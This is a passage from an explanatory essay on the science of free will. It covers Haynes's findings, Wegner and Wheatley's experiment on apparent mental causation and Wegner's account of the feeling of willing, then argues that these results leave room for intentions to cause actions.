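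In a press release published by the German science news service idw, Haynes and his colleagues said they did not know whether a person could still reverse a decision the brain had prepared in this way. They also said their study did not conclusively rule out free will.

### The feeling of having done it

In their 1999 paper *Apparent Mental Causation*, the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley instead studied what makes people feel that they intended an action. A participant and a partner rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor around a picture of many small objects, such as a swan, and stopped it every half-minute or so. The participant did not know that the partner was working for the experimenters.

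The participant heard music and occasional words through headphones. On some trials, the partner followed secret instructions to force the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The participant heard the object's name 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. Participants then rated how much they had intended the stop, and their ratings were higher when they had heard the word one or five seconds before it than at the other two times. Thinking of the object shortly before the cursor stopped made people feel more strongly that they had meant to stop there, although the partner had forced the stop.

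The effect was modest. On average, people rated the forced stops near the middle of the scale, so they were not convinced the stops were their own. They also had their fingers on the mouse and could not easily tell who was moving it. Still, the timing of the word changed how much they felt they had intended the stop, even though their actual contribution stayed the same.

Wegner developed this into a general theory in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002). He held that people feel they have willed an action if a thought comes just before the action and fits it, and nothing else seems to have caused it. He also collected cases of the opposite mistake. In facilitated communication, for instance, helpers steadied the hands of disabled people as they typed, and tests showed that the helpers were often producing the words themselves without realising it.

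Wegner concluded that the feeling of willing an action is an inference, not a direct perception of the mind causing it. In his view, unconscious processes produce both the thought and the action, and people mistake the thought for the cause. He compared the feeling to a ship's compass, which shows the ship's direction but doesn't steer it. He still thought the feeling was useful, because it helps people keep track of what they have done and feel responsible for it. The comparison resembles Huxley's steam whistle, and the view resembles epiphenomenalism, but Wegner's claim is about the feeling of willing, not all experience.

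The mouse experiment supports the claim that people can be wrong about having willed something, but not the much stronger claim that intentions never cause actions. Suppose the "close doors" button in a lift is disconnected, and the doors happen to close just after someone presses it. That person will wrongly believe that they closed the doors, but that is no reason to think that light switches don't work. Similarly, a person's sense of having willed something may be a fallible inference that is usually correct.

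To show that intentions have no effect on actions, an experimenter would have to change what people intend, keep everything else about them the same, and find that they act as before. Neither Libet nor Wegner did this. If participants had intended to ignore Libet's instructions, they would presumably not have flicked their wrists.

### What a late urge leaves open

The order of events Libet reported challenges the idea that a conscious decision starts each action and has no earlier causes in the brain. But a decision can have earlier causes and still cause the action, just as the nerve signal from a hot handle has a cause and still moves the hand. If the readiness potential contributes to a movement, it may do so by helping to produce a conscious intention, which then produces the movement.

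A person's reasons can also affect an action without a conscious urge just before it. Someone who burns a hand and decides to always use an oven glove may reach for it the next evening while talking to a friend, without noticing any urge to do so. The memory of the burn and the decision still explain the action. If a researcher showed that nerve cells became active a second before the hand moved, this would help explain how the reason had its effect.

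None of these studies bears on whether experience is physical. Libet's method relies on reports and voltages, which every theory of consciousness has to accept. A physicalist can say that the conscious urge is a later stage of the same brain process, while a dualist can say that the process produces the urge or that the urge influences the process. The results also don't strengthen the exclusion argument, which is about simultaneous causes. Even if Libet had found that the urge came a full second before the readiness potential, a physicalist would have looked for earlier brain activity and identified the urge with that.
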